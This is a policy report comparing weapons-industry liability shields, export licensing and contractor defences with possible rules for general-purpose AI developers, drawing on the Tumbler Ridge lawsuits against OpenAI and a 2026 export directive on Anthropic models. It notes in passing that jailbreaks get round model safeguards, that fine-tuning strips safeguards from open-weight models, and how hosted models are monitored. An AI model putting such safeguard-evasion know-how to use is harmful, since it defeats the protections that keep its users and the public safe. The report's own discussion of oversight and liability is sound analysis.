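# What Weapons Industry Liability and Export Regimes Imply for General-Purpose AI Developers

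## What is being compared, and why?

Weapons manufacturers are subject to rules that most other manufacturers are not. Some laws limit when victims of violence can sue them. Governments use export licences to control which foreign buyers manufacturers may supply, and a buyer often has to sign a certificate first, stating what the weapon is for and promising not to pass it on. Two events in 2026 raised the question of whether similar rules could govern general-purpose AI developers, the organisations that train models able to do many kinds of task without designing them for any one use.

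In April the families of seven people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. They blame the company for not telling the police about the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT and accuse it of aiding and abetting the attack. Thirty more complaints followed in September, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

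The other event came on June 12, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the order as an export control directive and said that complying required it to disable both models for all its customers. Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

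Rifle makers and AI developers both supply something that a stranger may later use to hurt people. But a rifle has few uses, and its maker knows them all, whereas a general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls such models "extremely polymathic". A rule that restricts one also restricts all of its harmless uses.

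### Answering for what someone else did

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring conduct that may cause them, and punishing those responsible.

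Negligence is the tort of carelessness. Suppose a landlord ignores a broken lock on the front door of a block of flats, and an intruder walks in and attacks a tenant. To win a negligence claim against the landlord, she has to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by being less careful than a reasonable landlord, that she suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, such as bodily injury, and that his breach caused that damage.

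To prove causation, the tenant must show that the attack would not have happened but for the broken lock, and that the landlord's neglect was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold the landlord responsible. The Congressional Research Service treats proximate cause as a matter of public policy, and it typically depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

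A lawsuit can fail because the defendant owed no duty, before anyone argues about causation. American courts do not generally require people to protect strangers from a third person's crimes. They make exceptions for certain relationships, such as landlord and tenant, and are more willing to hold a defendant liable for helping create a danger than for merely failing to stop one. An AI developer's liability therefore depends heavily on whether a court thinks the model added to the danger or the company only failed to report it.

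The landlord's reply is that the intruder did it. Judges once accepted that reply almost automatically, because they treated someone else's deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which broke the causal chain between the careless act and the harm. Modern law is less generous to defendants. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, puts the burden of proof on the defendant, who must show that the other person's crime came after his own conduct and that he "did not know and could not have reasonably foreseen" that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act.

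The instruction's notes add a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. A third person's crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made his conduct negligent. Locks exist to keep intruders out, so the landlord probably loses this point. The decisions in the notes are mixed, though. A 1993 ruling held that criminal conduct will ordinarily supersede earlier negligence. A 1979 ruling required a particular, foreseeable hazard to a foreseeable class of people, so a vague sense that someone might someday cause serious harm would probably not be enough.

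California's version matters because the Tumbler Ridge families sued there. It may not govern their cases, since OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

In a product liability case, the injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. Strict product liability does not require her to show that anyone was careless. A design is defective when it makes even a perfectly made unit unreasonably dangerous. Depending on the state, courts ask whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect or whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

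The effect of a third person's crime varies across these cases. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), which the Judicial Council of California quotes, a man threw concrete at a truck and the plaintiffs blamed the design of its windshield. The appeal court held that the superseding-cause instruction made no sense because the attacker had not thrown the concrete to take advantage of a weak windshield. A violent chatbot user may well have taken advantage of the alleged defect, so it is unclear how far that reasoning would help people suing an AI developer.

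It is also unclear whether product liability covers AI models. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, product liability requires commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover many free releases. He concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

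Aiding and abetting is a more serious accusation. A person is liable for someone else's wrong if he knew about it and gave substantial help or encouragement. Negligence, such as the landlord forgetting the lock, is not enough. He would have to do something like hand the intruder a key, knowing what the man meant to do. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the April suits, lists negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting among its claims against OpenAI.

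### Rules for after the harm, rules for before it

A liability shield is a law that bars or limits lawsuits against a class of defendants. Most tort law in the United States is state law, so Congress creates a national shield by passing a statute that preempts, or displaces, state law, either entirely or with exceptions for some kinds of claim. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA), which covers the gun industry, is one such statute. An injured person whose claim is barred cannot collect, even with strong evidence that the company behaved badly. Lawyers call a shield a safe harbour when it protects a company only if the company meets stated conditions, such as following a safety standard.

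An export licence is a government's permission to supply a controlled item to a foreign recipient. The exporter typically has to tell the licensing agency what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it, and the agency can approve, refuse or attach conditions. Proceeding without a required licence is unlawful even if no one is harmed. The June order greatly extended the use of licensing. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the two Anthropic models had not previously been under any export restriction, and the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad.

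An end-use certificate usually supports an application for a licence. The buyer, or the buyer's government, states in it who will use the item and for what, and promises not to pass it on without consent. The certificate is meant to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user or use. On its own it is only a signed promise, so its value depends on whether anyone can check it and what happens to a buyer who lies.

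The shield limits payment after an injury, while the licence and the certificate help decide beforehand who gets the item. A government can combine them as it likes. An American gun maker may be protected from lawsuits at home and still need a licence to sell the same gun abroad.

Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can also help prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. Ramakrishnan doubts that this incentive is enough for AI. He argues that fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks. He wants government or independent experts to check the work in advance. His argument supports oversight before release, though not necessarily a system like arms licensing.

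### What a developer can see and stop

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partner controls. Users reach the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. This gives the developer considerable power over how the model is used. Ramakrishnan describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for suspicious requests, and checks on age or professional identity before a user gets certain capabilities. Developers can also watch for jailbreaks, which are prompts or other techniques that get round a model's safeguards. They can correct the model after release and suspend customers. Anthropic kept customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks. When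 the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., the company began removing access for all users that day.

A rifle maker can do none of this once the rifle has left the shop. But the controls can fail. Ramakrishnan cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. Closing an account also may not keep its user out. According to Bond, OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack, but the shooter opened another, which the company says it learned of only after the attack.

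An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer cannot see what people type into their own copies or switch those copies off. It also cannot rely on its built-in safeguards, because a person with modest technical skill can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but Ramakrishnan reports that they have not yet succeeded. He adds that testing before release may miss some of a model's abilities, since users can later draw out new ones with fine-tuning or added software. If the developer finds a flaw after release, it can publish a better version, but the old copies keep working.

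Open release has benefits that a simple comparison with loose weapons leaves out. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights, and publishing them lets academics do this research without working for a large AI company. Open release may also keep the most capable models from belonging only to a handful of firms.

A developer can choose an arrangement between full public release and no release. It can give trusted researchers the weights and everyone else an API, or let the operators of critical infrastructure use a new model before the public does. Theft of the weights can defeat any of these limits, so a developer that never publishes its weights still has to guard them.

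### Three invented cases

*Case A.* For several weeks, a man uses his account with a hosted model to discuss an attack on his former workplace, including whom he blames, when the building is full, and how he might get in. The developer's systems flag the account. He later carries out the attack, and the victims' families sue the developer.

In California, whether a crime counts as a superseding cause depends on what the defendant could foresee at the time of its own careless conduct. A developer that keeps serving this user after the flag is still acting, so the families can point to the flag as evidence of what it could foresee. They would still have to prove that the developer owed the victims a duty, and that a reasonable developer would have read the conversations, closed the account or called the police. A liability shield with no exception for such facts would end the suit regardless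 of what the reviewers had seen.

*Case B.* The developer has also published the weights of that model. The man downloads them, runs the model on his own computer and has the same conversations. No system flags him, because nobody else can see what he types.

Here the developer's relevant conduct ended when it published the weights, perhaps a year before the attack. It knew at most that some downloader might turn violent. The families would have to argue that publishing this model was itself careless, given what the developer knew or should have tested for at the time, and the benefits of publication would weigh against that argument. If the download was free, the families may not be able to bring a product liability claim.

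*Case C.* A company registered abroad wants to buy API access to the hosted model. It says it makes logistics software. A holding company in another country owns its shares, and no public record names the people who own the holding company.

Nobody has been hurt, so there is no injury to support a negligence claim. A licence requirement would delay the sale until an official had reviewed the buyer. An end-use certificate would add a signed statement from the buyer, a company whose real ownership is in doubt. The developer could instead sell access and monitor the account, which a rifle exporter cannot do. But if the buyer resells that access, the developer may see only the requests, not who sends them.

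## What does the gun industry's legal shield block, and what does it allow?

American gun makers have had a national liability shield since October 2005, when Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). Cities and shooting victims had spent years suing the industry over crimes committed with its guns.

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors. It argued that the industry was a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety, because it created extra costs for the city's police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans had already sued, arguing that manufacturers were negligent because they did not use technology that would stop anyone but the registered owner from firing a gun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*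 (2025), plaintiffs from 30 states brought similar suits, partly to reduce the flow of guns into illegal markets.

Some of these suits made substantial progress. Ohio's Supreme Court let Cincinnati's nuisance claim proceed in 2002. The next year, after a trial, a federal court in New York found that the industry had created a public nuisance, but it dismissed the case because the NAACP, a civil rights group, was not entitled to bring it.

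### The argument in Congress

PLCAA's findings call it "an abuse of the legal system" to hold an entire industry liable for harm that others alone caused. The Act's supporters also argued that lawsuits could raise gun prices and that a single successful one might destroy the industry. The Act's stated purposes include preserving citizens' access to guns for hunting, self-defence and sport. Congress also objected to plaintiffs using judges to regulate the industry, which it considered the job of legislatures.

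Opponents replied that the bill would change the ordinary rules of negligence for one favoured industry. Senator Dianne Feinstein pointed out that a careless company can normally be liable even when someone else is too, like the landlord with the broken lock. Senator Jack Reed said critics of the lawsuits had exaggerated their cost. He said 57 of 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry, or about one in 175,000.

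Reed's figure shows that these suits were rare, but a rare suit can still ruin a company, and the figure counts Chicago's case against 38 companies as a single suit. But most gun companies were privately owned, so outsiders could not check their legal spending. Everytown Law's *Special Topic* chapter on PLCAA's legislative history adds that there was no evidence that any gun company had filed for bankruptcy over the pending suits. Everytown Law represents shooting victims against the industry, and its source for this point is a speech by Senator Ted Kennedy, who also opposed the bill.

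As a compromise, Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment that would have let people keep suing a gun company whose recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of a death or injury. Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse, and recklessness is going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. Earlier versions of the bill included the amendment, but the final law did not. The omission is significant because a company can behave recklessly without breaking any statute, and most of PLCAA's useful exceptions favour plaintiffs who can point to a violation.

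### The bar and its six exceptions

PLCAA bars "qualified civil liability actions" from federal and state courts. These are claims against gun manufacturers, gun sellers or their trade associations over harm that resulted from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun by the plaintiff or a third person. The Act also covers ammunition and gun parts. It applies to claims by government bodies, such as cities, as well as claims by victims. It bars requests for court orders and fines as well as damages, so a city cannot avoid it by asking a judge to make manufacturers supervise their dealers.

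To qualify for protection, a manufacturer, importer or dealer must hold a federal licence but does not have to meet any safety standard. PLCAA is therefore not the kind of safe harbour that rewards precautions.

Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for lawyers who sue the industry, explains that courts usually take the question in two steps. They decide whether the suit fits the definition, which most judges read broadly, and then whether one of six exceptions saves it. The exceptions allow:

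1. a suit against someone convicted of supplying a gun while knowing that the recipient would commit a serious crime with it, if that crime directly harmed the plaintiff;
2. a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment or for negligence per se, a form of negligence in which breaking a safety law counts as the careless act;
3. a suit against a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm (the predicate exception);
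4. a suit for breach of contract or warranty over the purchase of the gun;
5. a suit over injury or damage from a defect in the gun's design or manufacture, when someone was using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way;
6. an action by the US Attorney General to enforce the main federal gun laws.

PLCAA does not create a right to sue. A plaintiff who fits one of its exceptions still needs a valid claim under some other law, usually state tort law, and has to prove it. The Act also preserves the rights of people under 17, but only in suits that already meet one of the first five exceptions, so this clause seems to add little.

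The final clause of the fifth exception narrows it considerably. If someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, that act "shall be considered the sole proximate cause" of the death or injury. An owner whose rifle explodes in his hands can still sue the manufacturer, but a woman shot by a robber with a stolen pistol generally cannot, even if a cheap lock would have stopped the robber from firing it. In most criminal shootings, this clause would also defeat New Orleans's theory about owner-only guns.

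The clause also reverses the modern approach to superseding causes, because foreseeability makes no difference once the shooter's deliberate act was criminal.

Negligent entrustment is the exception closest to everyday ideas of carelessness. The statute defines it as supplying a gun or ammunition "for use by another person when the seller knows, or reasonably should know" that this person is likely to use it in a way that involves an unreasonable risk of physical injury to himself or others. The person must then use it that way. The exception does not apply to a company that only manufactures guns, because it covers only sellers, which the Act defines as importers, dealers and ammunition businesses.

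The shield still allows many suits against gun shops. In June 2012 a mother phoned Odessa Gun & Pawn and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold her one anyway, and the daughter killed her father. The mother sued for negligent entrustment and won in the Missouri Supreme Court. In January 2026 a federal jury in Maryland returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart in a case over a gun it sold to an employee who showed obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication. Everytown Law, which reports both cases, also describes a 2015 trial in Wisconsin that two police officers won against a dealer who sold a gun to an obvious straw purchaser, someone buying for another person who wants to hide his identity or cannot legally buy.

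In each of these cases, the dealer had met the buyer or had received a specific warning. A manufacturer that ships rifles to a wholesaler has usually done neither, so plaintiffs suing manufacturers have mostly turned to the predicate exception.

### Which laws count as gun laws?

The predicate exception applies when a manufacturer or seller "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of the gun, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. The broken statute is the predicate. One of the Act's two examples is falsifying or omitting the sales records that gun dealers must keep, or helping someone lie to make a sale look lawful. The other is helping to sell a gun to someone federal law bars from having one.

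Judges have disagreed for years about what "applicable" means. A law on dealers' records clearly applies to gun sales, but nuisance and consumer protection laws are harder to classify because they govern businesses generally. Gun companies argue that the word covers only statutes that mention guns, while plaintiffs argue that it covers any statute a court could apply to a gun sale.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York and Connecticut, rejected both readings in New York City's 2008 case against the gun maker Beretta. It accepted statutes that expressly regulate guns, that courts had already applied to gun sales, or that clearly involve the purchase and sale of guns. New York's general criminal nuisance law was none of these, so the city lost. The federal appeals court for California and its neighbours also rejected a nuisance claim in 2009, but an Indiana appeals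 court had accepted one in 2007.

Plaintiffs do better when they can point to a law written for gun dealers. In 2012, a New York court revived a suit by a student who had been shot with one of 87 handguns that a dealer had allegedly sold to a trafficker in a single transaction. The student and his father alleged that the dealer, distributor and manufacturer knew these were straw purchases and had broken federal record-keeping rules. The court found these allegations sufficient for the suit to proceed against all three.

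### The Sandy Hook families and Remington

In the best-known use of the predicate exception, families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012 sued the companies that had made, distributed and sold the killer's Bushmaster rifle, principally Remington. The families relied on the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices in general and does not mention guns.

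The families' case was about advertising. They said the defendants had promoted the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings", not for hunting, target practice or self-defence. The killer had dreamed as a child of joining the army, and the families argued that this made him especially susceptible to military-style marketing. They alleged that he chose this rifle over other guns available to him because its advertising associated it with the military.

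The Connecticut Supreme Court allowed this claim to proceed in 2019. It decided that a law is "applicable" to gun marketing if it can be applied to it, and noted that courts had already applied the Connecticut law to gun sales. It added that Congress must have known that consumer protection law was the usual way to police dangerous advertising. PLCAA's findings refer to harm "solely caused by others", and the court reasoned that a shooting is not caused solely by the shooter if the company's illegal advertising contributed to it.

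The families settled for $73 million in 2022. A court had let them try to prove their theory, but no jury decided whether the advertising influenced the killer, which would have been difficult to show. The ruling binds only Connecticut's courts, although lawyers elsewhere have borrowed the argument.

A suit now before the US Supreme Court takes the argument further. In April 2022 a man fired 239 rounds at the Edmund Burke School in Washington from an apartment across the street, Courthouse News reported. Two people he shot sued more than a dozen manufacturers of guns, ammunition and accessories under Virginia's false advertising and consumer protection laws. Daniel Defense's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the companies' request for Supreme Court review, objects that the plaintiffs do not allege that the shooter saw any of the advertisements. The Sandy Hook families had alleged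 a link between the marketing and the killer's choice of rifle.

The trial judge dismissed the suit, but a federal appeals court revived it in February 2026. The appeals court's opinion, published by FindLaw, set aside the judge's PLCAA ruling without deciding whether PLCAA barred the case. The manufacturers' petition to the U.S. Supreme Court concerns standing, the constitutional rule that a plaintiff's injury must be traceable to the defendant. The docket for *Daniel Defense, LLC, et al., Petitioners v. Karen Lowy* (2026) shows the justices were due to discuss the petition on December 4, 2026.

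### What Mexico could not show

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor for the cost of dealing with gun violence. Mexico has two legal gun shops, both on military compounds, but its government estimates that smugglers bring in 200,000 guns from the United States every year. US authorities report that 67.3% of the guns recovered in Mexico and traced between 2019 and 2024 came from the United States.

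Mexico's main allegations were that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers, failed to impose controls that would have stopped those sales, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to drug cartels, for example by giving them Spanish-language names. Mexico argued that PLCAA did not bar its suit because the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes, and helping a dealer break federal gun law would itself satisfy the predicate exception.

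A trial judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court reinstated it in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Mexico has a severe gun violence problem and focused on what it takes to be an accomplice.

The Court said that an accomplice must take part in a wrong and want it to succeed, and that knowing some customers will misuse a product is not enough. It compared two earlier decisions. In a 1943 case, a company was liable because it had joined "both mind and hand" in a customer's illegal activity. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the companies were not liable because they had been passive and largely indifferent to what some of their users did.

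Mexico's complaint looked much more like the Twitter case. Mexico did not identify any illegal sale that the manufacturers had helped to make, and it said that they treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones. It also did not show that the manufacturers, who mostly sold to distributors, knew enough about what particular dealers were doing. Failing to police dealers was an omission, and omissions do not normally make anyone an accomplice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Kagan as writing that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law. The design argument failed because many law-abiding people buy the same guns.

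The Court relied on the general law on accomplices, so AI developers accused of aiding and abetting can cite the decision too. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* points out, the Court did not decide how direct the causal link must be under the predicate exception. It also did not settle the meaning of "applicable", so the Sandy Hook theory survived. Even the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a commentary sympathetic to the gun industry, concluded that the decision left many questions open.

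Clarence Thomas, one of two justices who wrote separately, suggested that a plaintiff may have to show that a court or other tribunal has already found the company guilty or liable, not just allege that it broke a law. A victim would then often have to wait for a prosecutor or regulator to act, and could not use the predicate exception if none did.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson emphasised that Mexico had not tied its claims to violations of particular statutes. According to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit*, she wrote that Mexico was blaming the whole industry for "practices that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". On her reasoning, a legislature that wants gun companies to answer for those practices should ban them, and New York had already tried something similar.

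### New York writes its own predicate

New York City lost its 2008 case because the state's nuisance law was too general. In 2021, the state passed a nuisance law specifically about guns. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*, Judge Eunice Lee described it as imposing liability on gun industry members who knowingly or recklessly endanger public safety or health through their sale or marketing of guns. The law also requires them to use reasonable controls to prevent trafficking, theft and unlawful sales. State and local officials and members of the public can sue under it.

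The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, and 14 of its members challenged New York's law, arguing that PLCAA overrode it. In July 2025 the Second Circuit disagreed and held that the law fits within the predicate exception. To have the law struck down before anyone enforced it against them, the challengers had to show that it was "unenforceable in all its applications", as Insurance Journal's *Gun Makers Lose Appeal of New York Law Making Them Potentially Liable* (2025) reported, and they could not.

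The US Supreme Court refused to hear the industry's appeal on June 15, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits* (2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not mean the justices agree with it. A company sued under the New York law can still argue that PLCAA protects it on the facts of that case.

Second Circuit Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but called the state law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run" PLCAA, Newsday reported. He had a point, because if a state can order gun companies to behave reasonably and then treat every knowing breach as a predicate for a lawsuit, it has brought back much of the negligence law that PLCAA displaced. But Congress wrote an exception for state statutes and did not limit it to those that existed in 2005. The exception also requires that the company broke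 the law knowingly, which ordinary negligence does not require.

The industry's more basic complaint is that such suits are unfair. Its spokesman Mark Oliva told the Miami Herald that holding gun companies responsible for shootings was like making Anheuser-Busch and Ford pay for drunk driving. That is a good argument against a suit that blames a company merely for selling a lawful gun to a lawful buyer, but a weak one against a suit over straw purchases, where the alleged conduct is closer to that of a bar serving a man it knows is about to drive home.

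### State shields and state duties

Unlike New York, 32 states had their own laws giving the gun industry some immunity in early 2026, according to Everytown Law's *Special Topic* (2026) chapter on state laws. A plaintiff in one of these states has to overcome both PLCAA and the state's immunity, which may be broader.

Some state laws mainly restrict local governments, while others apply directly to victims. Kansas, for example, allows only the state to sue over the lawful design, manufacture, marketing or sale of guns, so its cities cannot. Several states also make an unsuccessful plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs, although each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. Only government plaintiffs face that risk in Missouri and Florida, but a bereaved family can also face it in Arkansas and Iowa.

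The most notorious example is from Colorado, where the parents of Jessica Ghawi, a 24-year-old killed in the 2012 Aurora cinema shooting, sued gun industry companies and lost. In 2015 a judge ordered the parents to pay more than $258,000 in legal fees, later reduced to $203,000. Colorado repealed its immunity law in 2023 through an act named after Ghawi. The state now has standards of responsible conduct for gun companies, and people injured by a violation can sue.

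California and New Jersey also adopted laws placing duties on the gun industry after the Sandy Hook ruling. Illinois has a law like New York's, written for suits against the industry. The City of Chicago (2025), which brought a nuisance suit against the industry 27 years earlier, has relied on the Illinois law in a suit against the pistol maker Glock.

Under these laws, neighbouring states treat the same company very differently. PLCAA set a national minimum of protection, but its predicate exception lets each state create new routes to liability, and states can add more protection on matters the act doesn't address.

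Members of Congress have tried both to lower and to raise that minimum. They have introduced at least one bill to repeal all or part of PLCAA in every Congress since 2013. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would settle most of the disputed questions in the industry's favor. It would override state laws such as New York's. It would also limit the predicate exception to knowing violations of certain federal gun and export control laws, or of equivalent state statutes that impose specific duties on gun companies alone. Connecticut's consumer protection law would no longer qualify.

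The draft would also bar all such suits by foreign governments, extend the shield to accessories such as optical sights, and entitle a successful defendant to recover its legal fees. It would limit negligent entrustment claims to harm caused by the person the seller directly supplied with the gun. This would help a dealer who sold a gun to an obvious straw purchaser who then gave it to the shooter.

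### What changed after 2005

There is little research on the effects of PLCAA. In a 2024 study cited by the Congressional Research Service, Mark Gius found that the Act contributed to an increase in the production and sale of handguns but had minimal effect on long guns, such as rifles and shotguns.

This is plausible, because a company that expects fewer lawsuits has lower expected costs and can produce more or charge less. But the effect is hard to isolate. PLCAA took effect nationwide on the same day, so there are no states without it to compare against. Anyone comparing sales before and after 2005 has to separate the Act's effect from other influences on gun buying, including the 2008 election and the Supreme Court's ruling that year that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home.

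The lack of an effect on long guns slightly strengthens the case that PLCAA raised handgun sales, because a general surge in demand for guns would probably have raised sales of both types. But buyers' tastes could still have shifted from long guns to handguns. Everytown Law describes how the industry's advertising moved from hunting and sport towards self-defence from the 2000s onwards. Buyers who want a gun for self-defence often choose a handgun, so some of the growth might have happened without PLCAA. Even if the whole estimate is right, it measures sales and doesn't directly show how many more people were shot.

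The evidence on litigation is weaker still. Everytown Law says PLCAA discouraged lawsuits for nearly two decades and led courts to dismiss some deserving ones. Its lawyers know which cases they turned down, but they also have an interest in the answer. Reed's count of 57 suits is a rough baseline for the years before 2005, and a comparable count for the years since would at least show whether filings fell. It would still miss victims who never found a lawyer willing to take their case. A count of dismissals would also mislead, because lawyers who know the statute avoid bringing the suits it most clearly bars.

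It is also unclear how far the shield changed companies' behaviour. During the 2005 debate, Reed asked what incentive a gun dealer or manufacturer would have to act reasonably if the bill passed. Dealers still have an incentive, because negligent entrustment suits survived and juries have awarded large sums. Manufacturers face less legal risk for carelessness alone. They still face prosecution and predicate suits if they knowingly break gun laws, but in most states a manufacturer that obeys every statute and ignores signs of trafficking among its dealers has a strong defence under PLCAA.

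The prediction that lawsuits would bankrupt the gun industry has not been fairly tested, because PLCAA blocked most of the suits that might have bankrupted it. In 2023 a federal appeals court considering New Jersey's law dismissed a similar warning from the trade association as a "bold assertion" without evidence. Remington went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020. The $73 million Sandy Hook settlement came later, so it cannot have caused either bankruptcy, although the cost of fighting the case may have contributed.

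## What protects the makers of military weapons from lawsuits?

Congress wrote PLCAA for an industry that sells many of its guns to civilians. Companies that build equipment for the US armed forces rely on other protections. The most important is the government contractor defence, which judges created without a statute.

### The helicopter hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

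An appeals court overturned the award. In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices agreed that federal law can protect a military contractor from such a claim. A supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

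The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky had not met this test.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, based his reasoning on the government's own immunity. People can sue the federal government for many careless acts by its employees, but not over decisions that the law leaves to an official's discretion. Choosing a helicopter design is one of those decisions, since an officer may accept a less safe aircraft to get one that fights better. If juries could make manufacturers pay for that choice, the companies would refuse the work or raise their prices. The government would then bear the cost of a decision that Congress had protected from lawsuits.

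This reasoning explains the conditions. Approved specifications show that an official, and not just the company, considered the feature. Scalia added the duty to warn because a contractor might otherwise hide a danger to avoid losing the contract.

He also gave two examples of purchases that the defence would not normally cover. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has made no real choice about the hatches. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and also include any safety feature that state law requires.

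Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that Congress had declined to pass such a defence despite years of lobbying by contractors. He also thought the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The defence covers harm to civilians as well as soldiers, and Brennan pointed out that it would have applied if the helicopter had crashed on the beach and killed children.

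An injured soldier who loses a suit against the contractor usually has nobody left to sue, because service members cannot bring tort claims against the government for injuries suffered in the course of their service.

### A narrower defence since 2026

In November 2016 a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. He worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The military had approved his employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban, but its contract made Fluor responsible for supervising him. Army investigators found that Fluor let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and that it failed to escort him off the base after his shift.

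Winston Hencely, a soldier whose skull was fractured and brain injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligence. Lower courts dismissed the case because the claims arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor that the government has directed to do "the very thing" the plaintiff complains about. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave the bomber unsupervised.

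Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that a state jury could not judge Fluor's supervision without also judging the military's decision to employ Afghans on the base. His argument has some merit, because the Army knowingly accepted part of the risk. But Fluor's alleged failures violated the Army's instructions, so holding Fluor responsible for them would hardly interfere with the Army's policy.

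The decision also matters when a company is sued over someone else's violence. Nayeb's crime was deliberate and Fluor did not want it to happen, but the company did not get federal immunity on either ground. Hencely still has to prove negligence under state law.

### Approval in advance: the SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that sold security equipment risked enormous lawsuits if their products failed to stop the next attack. Congress responded with the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act. A seller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for protection before any attack. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*, officials consider how effective and available the technology is, how much liability it could create, and whether the company could deploy it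 without protection.

DHS offers two levels of protection. A seller whose product receives *designation* must carry liability insurance in an amount DHS sets, and its liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount. If DHS requires $50 million of insurance and the victims prove $400 million in losses, they can collect no more than $50 million from the seller. The U.S. Code's *Risk management* section requires this insurance to cover the seller's suppliers and customers too.

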